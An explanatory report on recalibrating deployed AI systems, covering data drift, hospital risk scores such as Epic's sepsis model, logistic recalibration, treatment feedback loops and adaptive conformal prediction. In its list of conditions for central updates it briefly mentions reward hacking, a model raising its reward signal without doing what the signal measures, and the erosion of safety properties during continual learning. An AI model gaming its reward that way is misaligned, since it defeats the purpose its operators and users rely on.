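# Real-time recalibration of deployed AI systems, and whether central updates keep them aligned

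## What recalibrating a deployed AI system means, and what is claimed for it

Recalibrating a deployed AI system means adjusting a system already in use so that it continues to fit the world and the people it serves. Operators do this because a system that worked at release can fit less well later, even if nobody has changed it. This happened in 2020 to the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and raises an alert when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals held about a third fewer patients.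 Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020.

Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were right. Some of the rise came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average. But many hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and their wards were now filling with patients who had a viral disease.

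### Calibration, narrow and broad

In statistics, calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk turn out to have the disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) separates this from discrimination, which is the ability to rank people who will fall ill above people who will not. A model can have one without the other. For example, halving every risk that a well-calibrated model reports leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the probabilities much too low.

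The difference matters because doctors use risk thresholds to decide whom to treat. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that rank patients almost equally well. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimates risk, selects 206.

In the narrow sense, recalibration corrects such probabilities, but the word is now used more broadly. Bond's *Recalibrating Intelligence*, a vendor's page about customer data, uses "calibration" for anything from refreshing customer segments to re-engineering the whole model. In this broad sense, recalibration is any adjustment that restores the fit of a deployed system, including a chatbot that never states a probability.

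### How systems drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system meets, or in the link between inputs and right answers, that makes the system fit worse. Write X for the inputs and Y for the right answer. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, set out the three standard kinds:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the right answer for any given input stays the same. A classifier of portraits meets hairstyles that its training photographs did not contain.
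- Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(Y). Sepsis becomes twice as frequent on a ward.
- Concept drift is a change in the link itself, P(Y | X). Fertility clinics start to transfer fewer embryos, and a couple with the same medical details now has a different chance of a birth.

The kind of drift determines how much of the model has to change, though real cases usually mix several kinds. If an illness becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it, and its prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of illness rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds rise by the same factor, so a patient whose risk was 20% under the old model now has a risk of 36%. Adding one constant to the logarithm of the odds corrects every prediction. If the individual predictors have changed in importance, no single constant is enough, and someone has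 to re-estimate the model.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, a change in the baseline, from structural drift, a change in how patient factors relate to the outcome. Its data show how easily one can be mistaken for the other. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient factors and death, 15 differed between eras, which looks like structural drift. Yet the fitted model's baseline had drifted, while it still ranked later patients well because the changes in the associations had partly cancelled out.

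Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how often models get worse with age in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They took four standard types of model and 32 datasets, trained each model on one year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and repeated this over 20,000 simulated deployments. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, even though they had picked datasets with no abrupt changes.

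The 91% figure needs care because it counts slow decline and sudden collapse together. The 128 cases are also far from independent, since 15 of the 32 datasets are flight delays at American airports and 11 are share prices. I think the study's comparison of models on identical data is more useful. On the same weather records, a linear regression stayed accurate for years, while a neural network began to fail after about a year.

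Holzinger and Colletti ran a newer test on three datasets, with a wider range of neural networks. Most of their models lost about 3 points on a ranking score when sorting later scientific preprints by subject. The worst lost about 14 points of accuracy when classifying a century of American school portraits by sex. The two measures differ, so the gap between these losses is only indicative. On the portraits, the networks that were most accurate in their own period, at close to 93%, also lost the most accuracy, so a buyer who picks the model with the best score at release may be picking the one that will decline most.

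Both studies simulate deployment, whereas *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four clinical systems in actual use for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered them. One predicted transfers to intensive care. In its first six months, its discrimination fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when the stated risks are too extreme, went from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. The decline correlated more closely with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. Four systems in one organisation are a small sample, and the correlations don't establish cause, but they suggest that problems with input data explain some of what looks like an outdated model. Retraining may be the wrong fix in those cases.

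### What an operator can change

The shallowest change is to the output scale. The operator leaves the model alone and remaps its output numbers, as in the sepsis arithmetic above. The next layer is the settings around the model. For a chatbot, these include the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and the rules for when the software searches the web. Deeper still is stored memory, a database outside the model from which the software pulls notes into a conversation. The deepest layer is the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network.

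An AI system's outdated answers can sometimes be corrected without retraining the model. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture and got a flat denial. That version's training data ended in September 2024. Two days later the same question brought a correct answer, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The software had searched the web this time, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between.

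Changing the weights is more expensive and riskier. Training on new material can overwrite what a network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it by mixing old data in with the new, or by adding a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the added weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can make small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Developers can also retrain the model from scratch. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on an EU code site, describes a common compromise in which developers fully retrain the model every month or year and make incremental updates when something urgent comes up.

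In all of these an operator decides on the change. A system can also change through its own use, and Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort such learning into three levels by where it takes place. In-context learning happens within one session, so a chatbot that picks up facts during a conversation loses them when it ends. Storage-based learning writes to an external store that later sessions can read. Parameter-based learning changes the weights. In the stricter sense, continual learning is learning after release that persists, which excludes in-context learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow behaviour over time, because tests at release cannot show what a system will later learn.

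### What "real time" means

The phrase covers anything from an update after every observation to one every few weeks. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system near the fast end of this range, which matched drivers to riders and kept revising its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe that system and Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model, collect data and prepare the next update. It updates the model this quickly because its training method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained, so every update makes the previous batch stale.

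Slower cycles can also improve calibration. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated weekly retraining of a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. The average gap between predicted and observed admission frequencies was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without retraining.

However often operators retrain a system, they can't check its predictions until the outcomes are known. In Kopanitsa's four systems, that took one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. An operator who retrains hourly on outcomes that take a month to arrive is therefore correcting for conditions a month ago.

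How many users a change reaches matters as much as how quickly it is made. A central update is made by one operator and reaches every user of a system, while local adaptation affects only one site, organisation or user. Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts was local, and there was some reason for this, because alert rates rose at most of the larger hospitals in the study but varied a good deal among the smaller ones.

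### Three aims

Operators recalibrate toward three different things, and success at one is poor evidence about the others.

The simplest aim of recalibration is accuracy against a fixed answer. If a system predicts sepsis, the operator only has to wait to see whether the patient develops it. A second aim is obedience to a fixed specification, the operator's statement of how the system should behave. If the specification forbids giving out home addresses and a chatbot starts doing so after an update, testers can compare its behaviour with the text. The hardest aim is fit to a specification that should itself change because laws, norms or users' needs have changed. Operators can't judge success at this by checking a later event or an existing text, so somebody has to decide what the new specification is.

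In this report, a system is aligned when it does what it is meant to do for the people it serves. A specification may state that purpose imperfectly, so a system that follows its specification exactly can still be misaligned.

Much recent research concerns how the preferences and norms an AI system should follow change over time. In the usual training method for chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well with that model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that this optimises against "a static snapshot of preferences" while users and the world change. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, treat "continual alignment" as a separate training stage that deals with drifting preferences and safety constraints.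 *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) adds that users also adjust their expectations to the system, so both sides have to maintain alignment during use.

### The strong claim

All of that supports the claim that systems need updates. The stronger claim is that continuous adaptation keeps them aligned, and vendors make it most freely. JumpCloud's *What Is Continuous Alignment in AI?* describes a process that keeps an agent in step with human values and corporate policies, and promises far fewer policy violations without giving a measurement. Bond credits calibration with keeping models "aligned with reality". Wiles and Perri (2022), writing for the consultancy Gartner, forecast that by 2026 firms with the right practices for "adaptive AI" would beat their peers by at least 25% in how many models they put to work and how quickly, which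 has little to do with alignment.

Behdin and colleagues make the best research case for continued learning after release. They argue that the world is too complex for any system to represent fully, and that it keeps changing because of the system's own actions, outside causes, new goals that people set, and unforeseen situations. They conclude that no fixed system stays the best one available, and that the best system never stops learning from a reward signal if one remains after release. A reward signal is a number, computed from an outcome or a user's reaction, that the model is trained to increase. They answer the objection that a fixed, thoroughly tested system is safer by arguing that fixed systems either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. They grant exceptions, such as a checkers program that has solved the game, and limit their case to deployments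 whose signal "exists and can be trusted".

That limit matters most. Behdin and colleagues' examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and the share of suggestions that users accept. A click-through rate reliably counts clicks, but it doesn't measure whether those clicks served the user, and they note that a recommendation system changes its users' preferences by what it shows them. Lyft's results, over $30 million in extra yearly revenue and better pickup times, are good evidence for adaptation where the measure is close to the goal, but they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot stays honest.

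Applied to central updates, the claim becomes an argument. A system drifts, its operator detects the drift and sends everyone a correction, and so the system stays aligned. For the conclusion to follow, six conditions have to hold:

1. The change shows in the operator's data. Outcomes may arrive late or never, and people whom a system serves badly may simply stop using it.
2. The signal measures the real aim. Otherwise training invites reward hacking, in which a model raises the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.
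3. The correction leaves other behaviour intact. Catastrophic forgetting is one way for this to fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues list another, the erosion of safety properties as a system learns from use.
4. One correction suits every context. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for constant updates, yet also wants countries and communities to adapt shared models to their own values.
5. The operator catches bad updates and reverses them in time. The usual tools are a staged rollout, which releases an update to a small share of users first and widens it if nothing goes wrong, and a rollback, which returns everyone to an earlier version.
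6. Whoever controls the updates uses them for the stated purpose. A channel that can correct a system for everyone can also bend it for everyone.

How much these matter depends on the system. A hospital score that predicts a recorded event nearly meets the second condition by design, unlike a chatbot that learns from users' ratings. An unmet condition is not enough reason to leave a system alone, since Kopanitsa's four systems lost calibration without anyone changing them. Central updates have to be compared with the operator's other options, which are to freeze the system, update it more slowly, or let each site adapt its own.

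## Hospital risk scores: correcting predicted probabilities

Hospital risk scores suit recalibration best because the hospital later records whether the predicted event happened. The standard correction has only two adjustable numbers, and statisticians have known about it for over sixty years.

### Logistic recalibration

The method works on log-odds. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of about −2.20, and a risk of 50% has log-odds of 0. The correction is a straight line:

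new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces the formula to the statistician David Cox, who proposed it in 1958. An analyst finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to recent patients with known outcomes, using the old log-odds as the only predictor.

The number a raises or lowers everybody's risk, and b controls how far apart the risks are. A perfectly calibrated score has a = 0 and b = 1. Kopanitsa measured a b, or calibration slope, of 0.71 in an ageing intensive-care score. If a were 0, this slope would correct a stated risk of 90% to 83% and one of 10% to 17%.

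Often the main change is in how common the event is, and then the analyst can keep b at 1 and fit a alone. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, calls this recalibration in the large. Suppose a score predicts 10% on average and 20% of patients turn out to have the event. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39, so a is −1.39 + 2.20, or 0.81. A patient whom the score put at 30% has old log-odds of −0.85. Adding 0.81 gives −0.04, which is a risk of about 49%. (The 0.81 is exact if every patient starts at 10%. If their risks are spread out, the fitted a is slightly larger.)

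Since the same line applies to everyone, patients stay in the same order of predicted risk as long as b is positive. Recalibration therefore can't improve discrimination, as *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out. Improving discrimination requires reweighting the predictors or adding new ones, which takes more data.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes risk scores for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The system automatically checked each score's calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moving this window forward 500 patients at a time. An average gap of more than 3 percentage points between predicted and observed risk triggered an update. Every updating method tested cut that gap by about 10 percentage points compared with the original score, and changing *a* alone did almost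 as well as changing both numbers.

### How far scores slip without correction

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied how risk models perform when nobody corrects them. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would suffer a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital, then tested the models on the following nine years. All seven kept ranking patients well but increasingly overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

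*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, links the overprediction to falling event rates, which changing *a* can correct. The differences between the models coincided with changes in how the predictors related to kidney injury, which changing *a* can't correct. The linear regression aged better on Vela and colleagues' weather records, so the type of model seems a poor guide to how well it will age. In the thesis's models of death within 30 days, a regression that penalises large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, which suggests that caution in fitting may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

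A model's forecasts can get worse for years while it still ranks patients well. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and replayed the following six years. The model's ranking score rose from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A bed manager who saw only the ranking score would have thought the model was improving. Some of the increase in error was inevitable, because the 0.04 comes from the model's own training data.

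Retraining every six months raised the ranking score to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892. Davis and colleagues recommend updating in response to periods of rapid drift, much as was done with the COVID-19 scores, instead of on a fixed annual or biannual schedule.

### Correcting as outcomes arrive

A small correction can also run continuously, using a method that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*. Two of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which rules on planned changes to medical devices.

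If an analyst refits a and b to a handful of recent patients, the values can change erratically. Feng and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over the possible values, centred at first on the original fit. They update the distribution by Bayes' theorem after each new outcome and average over it to get the corrected risk, so a few unexpected outcomes move the correction only slightly. A second version of the method allows for a chance, at every step, that the right values have just changed. This lets it follow later shifts faster but makes it more sensitive to noise.

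The researchers replayed 108,002 admissions to the hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, from 2012 to 2020. The model had to predict which admissions would lead to a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, and 2,756 did. As these diagnoses became rarer, the original model overestimated the risk. It averaged 1.53 on a calibration index where 0 is perfect. The basic correction lowered the average to 0.69, and the second version lowered it to 0.45.

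The ranking score rose only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.907. It reached 0.925 only when the team also retrained the underlying model every 270 admissions and blended the retrained model with the original. Retraining alone ranked patients about as well (0.924), but its calibration was worse, at 0.66 compared with 0.48 for the blend (lower is better).

However the patients change, the method's average loss is mathematically guaranteed to be at most 5% higher than the uncorrected score's, a margin that the operator sets beforehand. The loss for each patient is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. Forecasting researchers have developed this kind of guarantee much further.

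The guarantee covers average performance over the whole period, so the corrected score can do worse than the original for a while. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the retrained model suddenly deteriorated. The blended predictions also got worse, then recovered as the method gave the retrained model less weight.

### One correction for two hospitals

Averaging over patients has a similar weakness. Suppose two hospitals of equal size use a risk score whose predictions average 10% at each. At the referral hospital 30% of patients have the predicted event, and at the district hospital 10% do. The operator pools the data, finds an event rate of 20%, and adds 0.81 to everyone's log-odds.

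In the pooled data, the average prediction now matches the average outcome. At the referral hospital, though, the score is still too low, giving 20% where 30% of patients fall ill. At the district hospital, the score was right before the correction and is now double the true rate. The old score needed a shift of 1.35 at the referral hospital and none at the district hospital. For a patient it put at 30%, those shifts would give 62% at the referral hospital and 30% at the district hospital, whereas the pooled correction gives 49% at both. If doctors treat everyone above 40%, the district hospital will now treat that patient unnecessarily.

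A guarantee about average loss does not rule this out. If every patient starts with a predicted risk of exactly 10%, the pooled correction lowers the average loss from 0.545 to 0.500 but raises the district hospital's loss from 0.325 to 0.362.

Separate corrections, however, are less precise because each is based on fewer patients. A hospital with 1,000 patients and an event rate of 3% sees about 30 events, enough to estimate *a* only to within about 0.36 either way, or a factor of 1.4 in the odds. If hospitals differ by less than that, a small one may do better with the pooled estimate.

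Feng and colleagues simulated this trade-off with two groups of patients, making up 20% and 80% of the total, which drifted by different amounts and at different times. Both groups needed correcting, so the pooled correction helped both. It lowered the calibration index from 1.37 to 0.59 in the smaller group and from 0.61 to 0.18 in the larger. A correction that could differ by group lowered the smaller group's index further, to 0.50, but left the larger group's at 0.23, slightly worse than under pooling. Their guarantee protects a particular group only if the operator runs a separate correction for it.

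### Epic's sepsis score

Epic Systems, the American medical-records company, faced this problem across hundreds of hospitals. The first version of its sepsis score, released in 2018, was a regression with fixed coefficients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. A random patient with sepsis got a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time. At the alert threshold, the score flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. By their counts, about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

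Recalibrating the score could not have fixed this, because it would have left the patients in the same order. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the quality of the ranking varied across several outside evaluations, from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Part of the problem was the outcome the developers chose for the model to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. The score also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could detect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis rather than the disease itself. A later test, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, supports that reading. The score ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when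 it used data from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when it used data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the model adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The bigger change was that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic still designs the model for all hospitals, but each hospital's records set its parameters.

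Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had fitted it to its own patients:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Ranking score | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
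| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's ranking score ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement can't be attributed to local fitting alone, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and no site ran the new version without local fitting.

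The fitting also did not make scores interchangeable between health systems. A score of 30 is more than twice the 60% threshold at Michigan but below it at Emory, so a single national alert threshold would still be a mistake. The rankings were weakest at the two systems with the most sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which covers nine hospitals, reports that the old version had also done worse where sepsis was more common.

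Local fitting takes work at every site. In August 2025, three years after the release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still on the old one. A central update could have switched every organisation at once, but to a model that none had checked on its own patients.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the sepsis rate and the model's measured performance both depend on how sepsis is defined, and local data can't settle which definition to use. They trained the new version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and ran it for five and a half months in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. They detected no drift. They then compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis.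 Of the same 198,494 encounters, 2.9% counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under the definition used for US public health surveillance, and 1.2% under the one used for hospital quality reporting. The ranking score was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

The choice of sepsis definition would directly affect a recalibrated probability. If an analyst fitted *a* to the quality-reporting definition instead of Sepsis-3, a patient's predicted risk would drop from 30% to about 15%. This is a rough estimate, because the definitions also pick out partly different patients. Somebody has to decide what counts as the right answer even for sepsis, which is close to the best case for having one recorded.

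### When treatment changes the outcome

All these corrections use the recorded outcome as evidence of the patient's risk. Once doctors act on a score, the outcome also depends on what they do. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk if left alone. The score gives 40%, doctors treat them all, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the cases, so 100 patients fall ill instead of 400. The score now seems to overpredict fourfold. An analyst who recalibrates it gets a = −1.79 and a new risk of 10%. If doctors treat only above 20%, they stop treating such patients, and 400 of the next 1,000 fall ill. Recalibrating again puts the risk back at 40%, so doctors resume treatment and the cycle repeats.

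Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may be the wrong response. A fall in the event rate caused by treatment can look the same in the data as an ordinary one. Lowering the predicted risks would have been right in Davis and colleagues' hospitals, where kidney injury had become rarer, but in the example above it takes treatment away from patients who need it.

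Pooling data across hospitals spreads the error to all of them. If half of a vendor's hospitals act on the alerts and half ignore them, patients with the same score might fall ill 10% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. The pooled rate is 25%, so the vendor lowers the score for everyone. If the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts for these patients stop, and the hospitals that had acted on them lose the most.

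A score can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. The patient dies without it, and retraining on such deaths lowers the estimate for the next similar patient. Checking calibration would not expose the error, because the patient died as the model predicted.

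A sepsis alert can change the label itself. When hospitals compute the Sepsis-3 criteria, they count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. A doctor who orders both because of an alert may create a recorded case, which makes the alert look correct. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that drift from changes in clinicians' behaviour has no standard solution. They find it somewhat reassuring that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the new version arrived, and that all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one. A steady rate is reassuring, but it could also occur if alerts prevented some cases and added others to the record.

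When developers prepared the fourth version of SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency admission, general practitioners could already see the third version's scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that practitioners might have acted on those scores, which could have affected the data used to train the new model.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, all with drawbacks. Feng and colleagues suggest the mildest, which is to wait before using outcomes to update the model so that hospitals can correct missed diagnoses. This improves the labels but slows the update, and it can't identify the cases that treatment prevented.

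A hospital could also hide the score for a random subset of patients and recalibrate on them alone. Their outcomes would show what happens under ordinary care without the score. But this would withhold a warning that may save lives, and the data would build up slowly. If a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year hid the score for 5% of them, it would have 1,000 patients to recalibrate on and, at a sepsis rate of 3%, about 30 cases. After a year, the estimate of *a* would still be uncertain by a factor of 1.4 in the odds.

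Lenert and colleagues prefer to build the treatment into the model, so that it predicts the outcome together with the intervention. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* likewise calls for models with explicit assumptions about treatment policy. In the example of the 1,000 patients, such a model would estimate a 40% risk without treatment and 10% with it, and the doctors would continue treating. But doctors treat the patients who look sickest, often for reasons that aren't recorded, and a model that doesn't account for those reasons can make a good treatment look useless or harmful. Feng and colleagues consider both random withholding and causal modelling hard enough to need further research.

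Some warning signs don't depend on outcomes. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, and a hospital can measure both on the day they occur. An operator can use them to detect that something has broken, but not to determine the right probability.

Running a score silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, gives the cleanest measurement because nobody sees the score and reacts to it. This is easiest before a hospital starts to rely on the score. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

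## Forecasts that correct themselves: what has been proved

Feng and colleagues guarantee only that, on average, a corrected hospital score does at most slightly worse than the score left alone. The best formal support for real-time recalibration is a stronger result, for forecasts that take the form of ranges. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a one-line rule that brings such a forecaster's long-run error rate to a chosen level however the data drift.

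### The rule

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated frequency. A power company might forecast tomorrow's peak demand as 500 megawatts, give or take 40, and want such ranges to contain the actual peak on 90% of days. Conformal prediction, the family of methods that Gibbs and Candès built on, sets the margin using the forecaster's past errors. A program sorts the last 1,000 errors from smallest to largest and uses the 900th as the margin, because 90% of those errors were no larger. The usual guarantee that the ranges will be right as often as intended assumes that the data were equally likely to arrive in any order, which is false when they drift.

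Gibbs and Candès let the 10% itself move. Their program has an error setting, which starts at 0.1 and changes after every outcome:

next setting = current setting + g × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last interval failed to contain the outcome and 0 if it succeeded. The step size g was 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 10%, a hit raises the setting by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0045:

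| Forecast | Setting used | Result | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | hit | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | miss | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | miss | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | hit | 0.0925 |

A lower setting means a wider interval. At 0.0920, the power company's program would use the 908th error in its sorted list instead of the 900th. One miss lowers the setting as much as nine hits raise it, so the setting drifts up or down over time unless the program misses one time in ten.

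### Why it works on any data

After T forecasts, the gap between the actual error rate and the target is at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (gT)

where a₁ is the starting setting. With a₁ = 0.1 and g = 0.005 this is 181/T, or about 0.18 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.018 after 10,000.

The setting's distance from its starting point is always g times the number of misses above or below target, so the proof bounds that number by showing that the setting stays within limits. When the setting is below 0, the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss, which pushes the setting back up. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, which pushes the setting down. Each step is smaller than g, so the setting stays between −g and 1 + g. The bound holds wherever the data come from, even if an adversary sees each interval before choosing the outcome.

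The formula gives a looser limit than necessary on too many misses, the error that matters more. From a start of 0.1, the setting can fall by at most 0.105, which corresponds to 21 surplus misses, so after 1,000 forecasts the error rate is at most 12.1%. The 0.18 comes from the limit on too few misses, and at 1,000 steps that limit rules nothing out because an error rate can't be 18 points below 10%.

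Low average error would not give the same assurance. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example in which the margin needed alternates between 0.5 and 1. A program that offers 0.4 and 0.9 falls 0.1 short each time, so none of its intervals contains the true value. Yet it has a lower loss, on the standard measure, than the best fixed margin, 0.75.

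### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks, measured as the square of each day's price change. They made forecasts with a standard financial model, refitted every day to the last 1,250 trading days, and compared intervals that used the adaptive setting with intervals that used a setting fixed at 0.1. Over windows of 500 trading days, the adaptive intervals' coverage (the share of outcomes they contained) strayed from 90% no more than chance would explain. The fixed intervals' coverage was well away from 90% for long stretches, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The paper's main comparison shows four stocks that the researchers picked because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12. Since both versions used the same daily refitting, the adaptive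 setting was correcting errors that refitting had not.

Their other test used data from the 2020 US presidential election to predict Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties. They added the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive. The fixed version's coverage dropped sharply when the count moved into a new time zone, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90%.

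The rule still depends on a sensible measure of error. In the stock test, the researchers divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much more widely around 90%, although the same bound applied. They also say that two domains are too few to show how well the method works under real drift in general.

### What a correct average can hide

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one for conformal prediction, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, show that useless forecasts can satisfy it. A forecaster can meet a 10% target error rate exactly by including every possible outcome on 90% of days and none on the rest.

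The adaptive rule can come close to this in a bad period. If demand jumps and the power company's program starts missing every day, 23 misses in a row will push the setting from 0.1 to below zero. The intervals then become infinitely wide, and it takes seven hits to bring the setting back to zero. The bound allows all of this, even though customers who needed a forecast during those weeks got ranges that were either wrong or too wide to be useful.

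An average over people has the same defect. If two groups are equally large, coverage of 100% in one and 80% in the other gives 90% overall. A group that makes up 5% of cases could have 0% coverage, and the operator's dashboard would still show 90% if coverage for everyone else was 94.7%.

### Coverage for each group

When groups don't overlap, an operator can run a separate copy of the rule for each, and the bound then holds for each group, but it takes longer to become tight for small groups. Over 10,000 forecasts, a group with 5% of the cases has 500, so its 21 possible surplus misses amount to 4.2 percentage points, against 0.2 for a single rule applied to everyone. Small hospitals face this trade-off when they recalibrate a risk score on their own patients.

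Separate copies can give conflicting margins when groups overlap. A 75-year-old with diabetes, for example, belongs to at least two groups. Bastani and colleagues' method handles any chosen collection of overlapping groups. It also requires the right coverage among the cases that received each particular margin, so it can't reach its target by alternating between margins that include every outcome and margins that include none. In each of these subsets, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks about as fast as chance variation allows.

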